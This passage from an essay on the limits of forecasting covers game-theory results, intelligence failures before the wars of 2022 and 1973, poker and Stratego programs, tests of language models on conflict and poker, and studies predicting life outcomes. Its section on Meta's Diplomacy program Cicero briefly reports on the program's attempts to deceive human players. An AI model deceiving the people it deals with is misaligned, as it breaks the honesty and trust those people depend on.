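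Suppose A forecasts that B will probably play tails. A will then certainly play tails too. But if B is a good forecaster, B will expect this and play heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them plans to choose at random. The other then needs to predict only the probabilities.

A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will play heads with a probability of 0.127, B will choose at random only if B's tastes for the treats make the two options exactly equal at that probability. Foster and Young assume that chance fixed the players' tastes before the game, anywhere within a continuous range. B's forecast depends on B's initial beliefs and the rounds played so far, so only a finite number of forecasts are possible. The probability of an exact balance is therefore zero, and in each round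 at least one player must be forecasting badly.

This short argument covers players who think only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and allows any starting beliefs and any method of learning from past play. It makes four main assumptions:

- Before small random changes to the payoffs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their options at random.
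- Those changes happen once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own.
- Both players are perfectly rational.
- They learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

Under these conditions, if the random changes are small enough, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. More precisely, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones never shrinks to zero. If the random changes follow a normal distribution, a weaker result holds for every game with finitely many players and options, guaranteeing only some chance that prediction fails.

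The theorem leaves open how often the bad forecasts occur. A draft described them as occurring in almost every period, but the abstract of the published paper, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, claims only that they occur "a positive fraction of the time", which could be small. The theorem also does not apply to outside observers, who may find stable patterns in the players' average behaviour. Nor does it rule out good forecasts by a player who learns the other's preferences directly, for example from a spy in the other's household who reports how much the other likes ice cream.

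Perfect rationality also matters. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike and colleagues (2016) studied players who pick a theory of their environment at random, favoring likelier theories, and then act as if it were true. These players don't always make the best response to their beliefs, but in the paper's theoretical setting they settle close to an equilibrium.

Governments are not perfectly rational and do not play the same game thousands of times, so the theorem is only a warning that more intelligence on both sides does not necessarily make either easier to predict. An opponent can use better forecasts to change course.

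### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In autumn 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine for the second time that year. It had sent about 100,000 in the spring and then announced their withdrawal, so the new build-up could also have been a bluff.

American and British agencies had secret sources as well as satellite pictures. By November 2021 they had concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to warn against it. In early December, American officials told reporters that the plans involved up to 175,000 troops and an attack early in 2022. But Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said on December 1 that he did not know whether Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. On February 18, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said for the first time that he was convinced Putin had made the decision.

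The agencies had apparently stolen the plan months before they felt able to predict that Putin would use it. Until February, either he had not yet decided or he had kept his decision more secret than the plan. Other evidence became harder to explain as a bluff. In late January, officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, and troops on an exercise need little of it.

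The French and German governments heard the American warnings but doubted that Putin would launch a full invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but Putin seems to have expected a quick victory, so forecasters needed to know what he believed, even if he was wrong.

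Public forecasters disagreed until Russia invaded Ukraine. The crowd's probability of an invasion on Metaculus rose in January and February 2022, while many experts on Russia still thought one unlikely. By then the American government had published much of what it knew, so forecasters had to decide how far to believe it. It had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and had its own reasons to publicise the threat, so this was the kind of problem Fearon describes. Because the warnings were public, the forecasts cannot show how well anyone could have predicted the invasion from troop movements and Russian statements alone.

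American officials foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. How well Ukrainians would fight was largely a mystery that stolen Russian plans could not have resolved.

### The surprise attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, after massing their armies in plain view. Israeli military intelligence saw the buildup but attributed it to an Egyptian exercise and Syrian defensive measures. On October 5, its head still thought war was unlikely.

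His analysts relied on a theory, later called "the Concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory had some support from secret sources and had once described Egyptian policy well. But President Anwar Sadat had since decided to fight a limited war without those weapons.

Earlier alarms also made Egypt's troop buildup weaker evidence that it planned to invade. Egypt had held large exercises before, and in the spring of 1973 Israel had strengthened its forces against an attack that never came. Egypt therefore looked like a country that massed troops whether or not it meant to invade.

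Other clues should have counted for more. On October 4 and 5, the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria. Suppose that such an evacuation was 18 times more likely if war was coming than if it was not. An analyst who had put the chance of war at 10% should have raised it to 67%, while one who had put it at 1% because they trusted the Concept should have raised it only to 15%.

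A well-placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, warned Israel the night before the attack. He had also warned of a war in the spring, one reason some officials doubted him. Israel began a full mobilisation only on the morning of the attack.

Israeli analysts in 1973 had much of the important evidence themselves, whereas the forecasters of 2022 had to judge another government's claims. The Israeli question was therefore partly computation-limited, although hindsight makes the right reading look easier than it was. An analyst who raised the alarm at every Egyptian exercise would have been wrong many times before being right that October.

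### Tests of AI on conflict

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, could predict escalations of violence in 22 countries. Violence counted as escalating if deaths in armed conflict over a 30-day period exceeded their recent level by more than 30%, which happened in 132 of the 660 test cases (20%).

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations that the alarms predicted. It runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Persistence means forecasting escalation if deaths have already been rising fast. Its score in the table combines the paper's results for three groups of countries.

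| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Forecasting escalation every time | 0.33 |
| Persistence | 0.31 |
| Simple statistical model of recent violence | 0.40 |
| Llama, given only the country and dates | 0.37 |
| Llama, with recent counts of violent events | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, given only the country and dates | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, with recent counts of violent events | 0.17 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries that get the least English-language news coverage relative to the violence they suffer. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, and so missed the five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones rather than forecasting changes within them.

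The comparison favours the statistical model, which received figures on recent deaths and how fast they were rising. These bear directly on the question, whereas the language models received at most a three-month trend in the number of events. Both language models also date from 2024 and are far behind the best of 2026. But extra evidence made their forecasts worse, which is a real weakness because a good forecaster can ignore evidence that does not help. The test covered changes in violence, often in wars that had been going on for years, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can predict the start of a war.

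Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, came closer to that question. They gave several newer models news reports about the crisis between the United States and Iran, with the reports cut off at 11 successive moments in February and March 2026. The war began after the models' training data ended. The earliest questions date from February 27, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

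The models had much the same evidence as the analyst in the troop example. American forces had gathered on a huge scale, while mediators reported progress in talks at Geneva. All the models recognised that strikes could be imminent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that after such a build-up the United States could not back down without losing credibility. But when Li and colleagues asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher probability and treated the troops mainly as leverage. These answers fit poorly with their earlier warnings about strikes, and comparing the two would have shown this without any new intelligence.

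Li and colleagues call the work a case study of how models reason, not a forecasting benchmark. They chose a crisis that had already become a war, so a model that expected every crisis to escalate would have done well on the questions about the war's outbreak. A fair test would include crises that looked just as dangerous at the time but ended peacefully, such as the Russian build-up in the spring of 2021.

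## Poker and other games with hidden information

Poker is a better test of how well a perfect reasoner could do against an opponent who hides something than international crises, which are too rare and too different from one another. It is an imperfect-information game, which means that players cannot see everything relevant, such as each other's cards. Its rules are exact, people can play it millions of times, and researchers can calculate nearly perfect play for some versions. They can therefore separate what a player gains by thinking harder from what the player could gain only by seeing the opponent's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) quotes John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, as saying that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

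### One hand of poker

Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, are near the end of a hand with $1 in the pot. The bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal chance, and only he knows which. He can bet $1 or check, which means not betting. If he checks, they show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If he bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching his $1. Calling wins her $2 (the pot and his bet) if he is bluffing and loses her $1 if he is not.

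The bettor should bet every winner, since checking never earns more. He should bluff with a loser only some of the time. If he never bluffs, she will fold whenever he bets, and his winners will earn only the pot. If he always bluffs, half his bets will be bluffs, and she will profit by calling every bet.

If he bluffs with half his losing hands, two-thirds of his bets come from winning hands. Her call then loses $1 two-thirds of the time and wins $2 one-third of the time, which averages zero, so she cannot gain by calling more or less often. If she calls half the time, his bluff wins the $1 pot as often as it loses $1, so he cannot gain by bluffing more or less often. Together these strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players have to choose at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

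The table shows the caller's average winnings per hand, in dollars.

| The caller | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with half his losers | Bettor bluffs with every loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Calls half the time (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always calls | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sees the bettor's card | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The caller can work out the equilibrium strategy before meeting her opponent. It earns 0.25 however often he bluffs, so he cannot exploit it, but it earns no more when he bluffs too much. To profit from that mistake, she needs a model of how he plays. If she notices that he bluffs with every losing hand, she can call every bet and earn 0.50. But he may notice and stop bluffing, and then calling every bet earns her nothing.

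She cannot work out from the calculation or the model which card he holds this time. A mirror behind his chair would show her the card and raise her winnings against the constant bluffer to 1.00. Against the equilibrium bettor, she would earn 0.75 with the mirror as long as he did not know about it. If he found out, he would stop bluffing and she would earn 0.50, still twice what she could earn without the mirror.

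A poker player's winnings are a poor guide to how well she can forecast her opponent's card. Suppose he is equally likely to hold a winner or a loser, and always bets his winners. If he bluffs with half his losers, a check shows that he holds a loser, and a bet leaves a one-in-three chance that he does. The best Brier score she can expect over all hands is 0.17, and more computing cannot improve it. If he bluffs with every loser, she learns nothing from his bets and her best expected score worsens to 0.25, but she can earn twice as much from him as when he bluffs with half.

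### How a program finds an equilibrium

Real poker has far too many decisions to solve by hand. The most widely used method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), dates from 2007. A program plays against itself and keeps track of what it should have done. It treats all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, because the player's own cards and the betting so far are the same, as a single decision point called an information set. At each one, it repeats these steps:

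1. Calculate what each possible action would have earned on average, given how both sides currently play.
2. Subtract what the current strategy earned there. The difference is the regret for not having taken that action, and the program adds it to a running total.
3. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their total regret, ignoring negative totals. If calling has a total of 3 and folding has 1, call 75% of the time.
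4. After many rounds, average the strategies from all of them.

In the betting example, the program might start with a bettor who bluffs with every loser and a caller who always folds. The caller earns nothing but would have earned 0.50 by calling, so regret builds up for calling and she starts to call. Bluffs now lose money, so the bettor bluffs less. He then bets mostly with winners, so calling loses money and she returns to folding. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages settle towards bluffing half the time and calling half the time.

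The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights regret. CFR weights the regret at each decision by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it. If the program instead weighted regret by how often the player actually reached each decision, it would learn nothing about later decisions when the player always folded early.

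Keeping regrets separately for each decision greatly reduces the computation. Leduc hold'em, a simplified version of poker with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 complete plans that specify what to do at each one. CFR needs only a few numbers for each information set. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies must approach an equilibrium as the average regret per round falls towards zero.

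### How much computing can gain in limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling and his co-authors announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They used CFR+, a faster version of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that once looked bad can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. After they removed duplicates, the game had about 14 trillion information sets. The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days.

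Poker players measure results in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. The finished program, Cepheus, would lose an average of only about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands to a perfect opponent who knew its whole strategy. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

Researchers therefore know that in this game a superintelligence could gain at most 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands against Cepheus by thinking harder. An ordinary player who could see Cepheus's cards would win far more. This result came sooner than some experts expected. In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that nobody was likely ever to solve full-scale poker.

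Cepheus is almost unbeatable, but it does not win as much as possible from weaker opponents. Bowling and colleagues played it against older programs and calculated how much a perfect counter-strategy to each would have won. A 2007 program called Hyperborean lost 2.7 big blinds per 100 hands to Cepheus but would have lost 30 to the counter-strategy. Its 2009 successor lost only 1.9 to Cepheus but would have lost 44 to the counter-strategy. A program can therefore do well against a sound opponent and still have serious weaknesses. A real opponent would have to discover those weaknesses through play, so it would probably win less than the perfect counter-strategy.

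An equilibrium player still profits from some of an opponent's mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A frequency mistake means choosing a sensible action too often or too rarely, as the constant bluffer does, and it loses no money against an equilibrium player. A value mistake, such as checking a certain winner in the betting example, loses money even against an equilibrium player.

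People make many value mistakes. Bowling and colleagues studied the 821 people who played at least 500 hands against Cepheus on a website. They ranked these players by their results in half of their hands. In the other half, Cepheus won 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands from the best fifth and 22.5 from the worst fifth. Professionals commonly aim to win about 5 per 100 hands from a weaker opponent, and Cepheus won more than that without learning anything about the people it played.

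### Larger games

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which gives the two-player version about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve in the same way. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bets together. During play, it recalculated the rest of each hand in finer detail. Overnight, it filled gaps in its own strategy by adding the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that it handled worst. It did not look for mistakes in its opponents' strategies.

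Brown and Sandholm's 2019 poker program, Pluribus, played against five people at once. It searched only a few moves ahead and allowed for several ways each opponent might play from there. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses, because what one player loses may go to someone else. Pluribus still won, though the estimate of its winnings had a wide margin of error.

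These methods depend on poker having only 1,326 possible two-card hands. Stratego, a board game in which two armies hide the ranks of their pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to doubt that this ranking showed superhuman play. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, whose weaknesses they could safely have exploited repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

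Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learned by playing against itself. Early in training, it changed its strategy in large steps while a penalty kept its play varied, and both the steps and the penalty shrank later. This kept the two sides from endlessly countering each other's latest strategy. Before each move, Ataraxos sampled possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, simulated play after each candidate move, and shifted its strategy towards the moves that did best. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

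*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays fog-of-war chess. In this game, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online war game with hidden information.

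| Program | Game | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Four professionals | Won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit hold'em | Five professionals at a time | Won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands |
| Obscuro | Fog-of-war chess | The top-ranked player | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
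| Ataraxos, without search | Barrage Stratego (8 pieces a side) | Three of the top four players | 91 wins, 50 losses, 9 draws |
| Straka and colleagues' program | Generals.io | The two strongest players | 221 wins, 85 losses |

Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him. A series of 20 games is short, but the program also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

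### Winning without identifying the hidden cards

These programs did not need to work out what their opponents were hiding. At each move, Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands of them. It then picks a few hundred at random, without trying to judge which are likely, and calculates a strategy that works well across them. Obscuro beat the best human player this way, though Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of how opponents behave could improve the choice of positions.

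Sokota and colleagues tested how much Ataraxos gained from better guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces. Its Elo rating was 2,218 with a trained model of those pieces, 2,148 with a cruder model that assumed the opponent had moved at random, and 2,095 without any search before each move. The trained model therefore seems to add about 70 points over the cruder one, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% expected score, although the margins of error for the two models overlap. A version of Ataraxos with neither search nor a separate model of the hidden pieces beat three former world champions at Barrage Stratego.

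A neural network may learn to treat a suspicious piece with caution without outputting a probability that it is a bomb. None of these studies compared programs with people at identifying hidden pieces, so the programs may have been better than people at that too. The studies show only that superhuman play did not require accurate explicit predictions.

Part of the programs' skill was being hard to predict. Players found Ataraxos's starting arrangements less regular than a person's, and the ranks of its pieces harder to guess from their moves. They also said it seemed uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place. A forecaster might find the result of a battle harder to predict in a game between two such programs than in a game between people.

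Ataraxos played much worse when it relied too heavily on a prediction of its opponent. During its search, it assumes that both sides will play as it does, and a penalty limits how far that assumption can move it from its trained strategy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, its rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating with no search at all. The search had found moves that worked against Ataraxos's own style of play but not against other opponents, which is the same risk a poker player takes by always calling.

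Obscuro kept improving with more computing time, but each doubling helped less. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56% against a version given half that time, but with 16 seconds it scored only 52% against a version given eight. Ordinary chess programs also gain less from each doubling, so hidden information may not be the cause.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models are much weaker at poker than these specialised programs. Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's program, which plays close to an equilibrium, and adjusted the results for luck. GTO Wizard sells poker training built on that program, so it has an interest in showing that the program is hard to beat.

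GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who folded every hand. GPT-5.3, the best of the models tested in early 2026, lost 16. More reasoning did not clearly improve its results. Its highest reasoning setting cost $1,041 and lost 16, while the next one down cost $288 and lost 18, and the margins of error overlap.

GPT-5.3 made some errors unrelated to hidden information, such as misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands. For example, it treated two cards of different suits as the same suit. A more fundamental problem was that it chose the best action for the hand it held without considering what its play across all the hands it might hold would reveal. It re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could recognize a re-raise as a sign of strength and fold.

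The test did not penalise this predictability, because the opposing program does not adapt to individual players. GPT-5.3 would probably lose more to an opponent who learned its habits. The test also did not measure whether a language model could spot and exploit a weak player.

In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven language models played 50 tournaments against each other, and no model led on every skill. Keeping a memory from one game to the next, which should help a player learn its opponents' habits, helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. The tournaments had only 1,000 hands in all, so some of these differences may be luck.

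*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger contest on Game Arena, a site run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. GPT-6 Astra came first among 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em. Skill at other games did not reliably carry over to poker. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at most board games but lost to it at poker by 118 matches to 82, although Sol also wrote more than twice as much reasoning per turn. The models played only each other, so the ranking does not measure how close any of them is to professional or equilibrium play.

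### How far poker resembles politics

Some security problems are enough like poker for the same methods to work. Bowling and colleagues mention software that helps to schedule airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols. If a patrol boat can watch one of two equally attractive harbours each night, and smugglers who know where it is will use the other, the coast guard should choose at random. A forecaster who understood this strategy perfectly would still have a Brier score of 0.25 on where the boat will be tonight, while a smuggler who had learned the boat's location from an insider would score 0.

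Most political conflicts lack the features that make this work. In the betting example, both players know the stakes. The caller loses $1 when she calls a winner. If she lost more than $2, she should never call, because she would lose money on average even against someone who bluffs with every loser. A government that cannot tell whether its losses in a war would be one or three times the value of what is in dispute therefore cannot calculate whether to challenge half of its rival's threats or none.

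Governments also get too few chances to learn each other's habits. A bettor who bluffs with half his losing hands bets on 75% of all hands, so he would bet eleven times in a row only about 4% of the time. A caller who sees eleven straight bets therefore has good reason to suspect that he bluffs more often than that. Two poker players can get through eleven hands in a few minutes, but few pairs of governments face eleven similar crises, and their leaders change in between. Even with many repetitions, rational opponents may never learn to predict each other, according to Foster and Young's theorem.

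A poker player can list every hand the opponent might hold and knows how likely the dealer was to deal each one, but nobody can write such a list for a foreign government. Before the 1973 attack on Israel, the intelligence analysts' main theory left out the limited war that Egypt was planning. In politics, players may also break or change the rules. Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, and nobody has one for a cabinet or an alliance.

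In most political conflicts, both sides can gain from agreement, and many conflicts involve several countries. An equilibrium strategy gives much less guidance in these cases. Suppose two allies must defend two mountain passes and cannot communicate. Either ally could take the north and leave the south to the other. Both arrangements are equilibria, and no calculation shows which one the other ally has in mind. Ataraxos averaged 24.7 points out of a possible 25 in the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but its partner was a copy of itself and had the same habits, which a stranger would not share.

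### Predicting and persuading people

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to this kind of politics. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, but their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The game has no dice or cards, so almost all the uncertainty comes from what other people will decide.

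In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people and exchanged messages with them in English. The team also trained Cicero on records of more than 40,000 online games between people, because a program that learned only by playing copies of itself could develop habits that no human ally would understand. Cicero predicted each player's orders from the position and the conversation so far. It then chose its own orders, assuming that the others would pursue their interests while playing much as people normally do. A language model wrote messages that fitted the chosen plan, and filters removed any that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position.

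Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Unlike Cepheus, it needed a good model of people, and no amount of computing could have replaced the data on human play that it learned this model from.

Cicero's skill at persuasion is less clear. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games to separate its negotiating from its tactics. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty persuading and deceiving them, and concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. Cicero also had advantages that no foreign ministry has. The map and the rules never changed, every player was trying to win the same game, and thousands of people had already played that game from the same starting position.

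## Whether richer data and stronger models raise the ceiling

Researchers can calculate how much a perfect player could gain in limit hold'em, but nobody can calculate how accurately a perfect forecaster could predict an election or the course of a person's life. Researchers can instead keep the question fixed, improve the data or the method, and see whether forecasts get better.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

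*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict what would happen to American teenagers and their families. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents, teachers and children, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

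The researchers had also collected data when the children were 15 but had not yet released them. The contest's organisers chose six outcomes from that age: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. They gave contestants the outcomes for half of the families and used the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than real forecasting, where forecasters have no outcomes from the period they are predicting.

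The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², the proportion by which a forecast reduces the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Economists call the same measure forecast content. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the best entry's typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

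A benchmark model with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or a close proxy for it, at age nine.

A forecast of a rare event can score low and still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because base rates differ, from 23% for job training and 21% for losing a job to only 6% for eviction. Suppose that 60 families in 1,000 will be evicted. A forecaster picks out 100 families, 22 of whom will be evicted, and correctly gives that group a 22% chance of eviction. The other 900 families include the remaining 38 evictions, and the forecaster correctly gives them a chance of about 4%. The R² is only 0.05, yet a charity that could help 100 families would reach 22 of those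 facing eviction by using the forecast, compared with about 6 if it chose families at random.

The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and averaging the entries helped little. The same families were hard for everyone to predict, especially those with unusual outcomes. This would happen if the data contained little information, because every sensible forecast would then stay close to the average, but it would also happen if the data contained a strong signal that none of the methods could find.

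Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped run the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables, and that it was too early to know which. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction, goes further, describing "structural constraints" on predicting people's lives. The contest alone can't support that conclusion, because it covered one group of families and one set of variables, from which the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy.

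Arvind Narayanan, who helped design the contest, thinks geopolitical forecasters are already near the limit. In *Limits to prediction*, an introduction to their Princeton course, Salganik and Narayanan (2024) write that the best predictions of social and natural events fall well short of what people expect. They treat the reasons as an open question.

### Where the errors came from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They focused on grades and deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the winning algorithm predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

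Some of the causes arose after the data were collected. Bella had a happy childhood with two working parents. After she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. In the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The algorithm predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but his actual average was 1.75.

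Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The algorithm predicted 3.04, and she got 3.75. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

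Better questions at age nine might have improved the forecasts for Lola and Hennessey, but only a later forecast could have helped in Bella's case. The interviews do not show how much of the total error each kind of cause explains, and they may make the causes look clearer than they were. A family that knows a child did badly can usually think of a reason, while other children lose a parent and keep up their grades. Lundberg and colleagues say only that these events may have caused the unexpected outcomes. They found no short list of extra questions that would have made the forecasts much better.

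Asking many more questions creates a different problem, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. This is the forecaster's own mistake, which for probabilities is (p − q)². Suppose that every variable has two possible values and that a child's grades depend slightly on whether two particular variables match. The 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs, and the teams had 2,121 children to learn from. If the real pair correctly showed whether a child was above or below average 55% of the time, more than a hundred useless pairs would do at least as well by chance, but with ten times as many children, practically none would.

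Adding variables can lower the irreducible error but still make forecasts worse, unless the forecaster also has more cases or already knows which variables matter. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts on people's lives know this.

### Government records and language models

Government records cover far more people than a survey can. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish data. It treats the events in a person's life as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words in a sentence. One version predicts whether a person will die within four years.

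Lundberg and colleagues cite life2vec to show that such records may cover many more people and variables than a survey, but warn that the variables may be less useful. A population register might show that Hennessey lived with her mother, but not how they got on. Success at predicting deaths also doesn't show that the same records would have improved the forecasts of grades or evictions, since they would have to be tested on those outcomes.

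Accuracy figures for predictions of death also need careful interpretation. Suppose that 2% of a group will die within four years, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of those who die and 80% of those who survive. In a group of 1,000, it flags 16 of the 20 who die and 196 of the 980 who survive, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags survive. Predicting that everyone will survive would be right 98% of the time.

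A better model can also get more out of survey data. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that reads part of a person's history from a long-running survey and predicts the next event and the age at which it happens. It got both right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When the next event was death, it was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the best alternative. The older methods had missed useful information in the data, so for them these questions were partly computation-limited. But the next event in a life is often a normal step such as finishing school, and it may come soon, so predicting it is a different task from predicting a nine-year-old's grades six years later.

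### How far a tweet will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets containing links, which 51 million users had posted in February 2015. They predicted how many times other people would retweet each one, using only information available before it was posted. Forecasts made after watching a tweet's first few hours are much more accurate, but they come too late to help its author write a successful one.

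The link's content barely helped prediction, and R² stayed below 0.05 even with the link's past success included. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had retweeted that user before raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the 183 million tweets with complete information. The other variables added almost nothing, and the user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the variables together.

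Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably random, though they acknowledged that new variables or methods might help. An earlier study of Twitter also found that other variables added little to predictions based on past success, but its best R² was only 0.34. Better data and methods probably explain some of the improvement since then, although the two studies used different tweets.

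To see how much error chance alone could cause, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, which determined how likely people were to pass it on, but whether any particular person did so was random. They released posts from 10,000 users at 800 levels of infectiousness and repeated each combination 1,000 times.

If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the infectiousness and the first user could reach an R² of 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15% around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, even if the forecaster knew each post's exact value. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because the most infectious posts spread furthest and their spread also varies most from one run to the next. Small errors in estimating infectiousness lowered the limit further. In one case, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical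 error grew from 20% to 30%.

The simulation shows that a forecaster can know everything about a post and its author and still make large errors. It does not prove that real tweets have the same limit. Martin and colleagues assumed that each decision to share a post was random, whereas real users have reasons. A forecaster who knew what each follower liked and which followers were online might predict some of their decisions.

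### Running the same world again

A forecaster who knows everything about the starting point can at best predict the average result of many reruns from that point. The variation between reruns is irreducible error, so researchers can measure it without finding the best forecaster.

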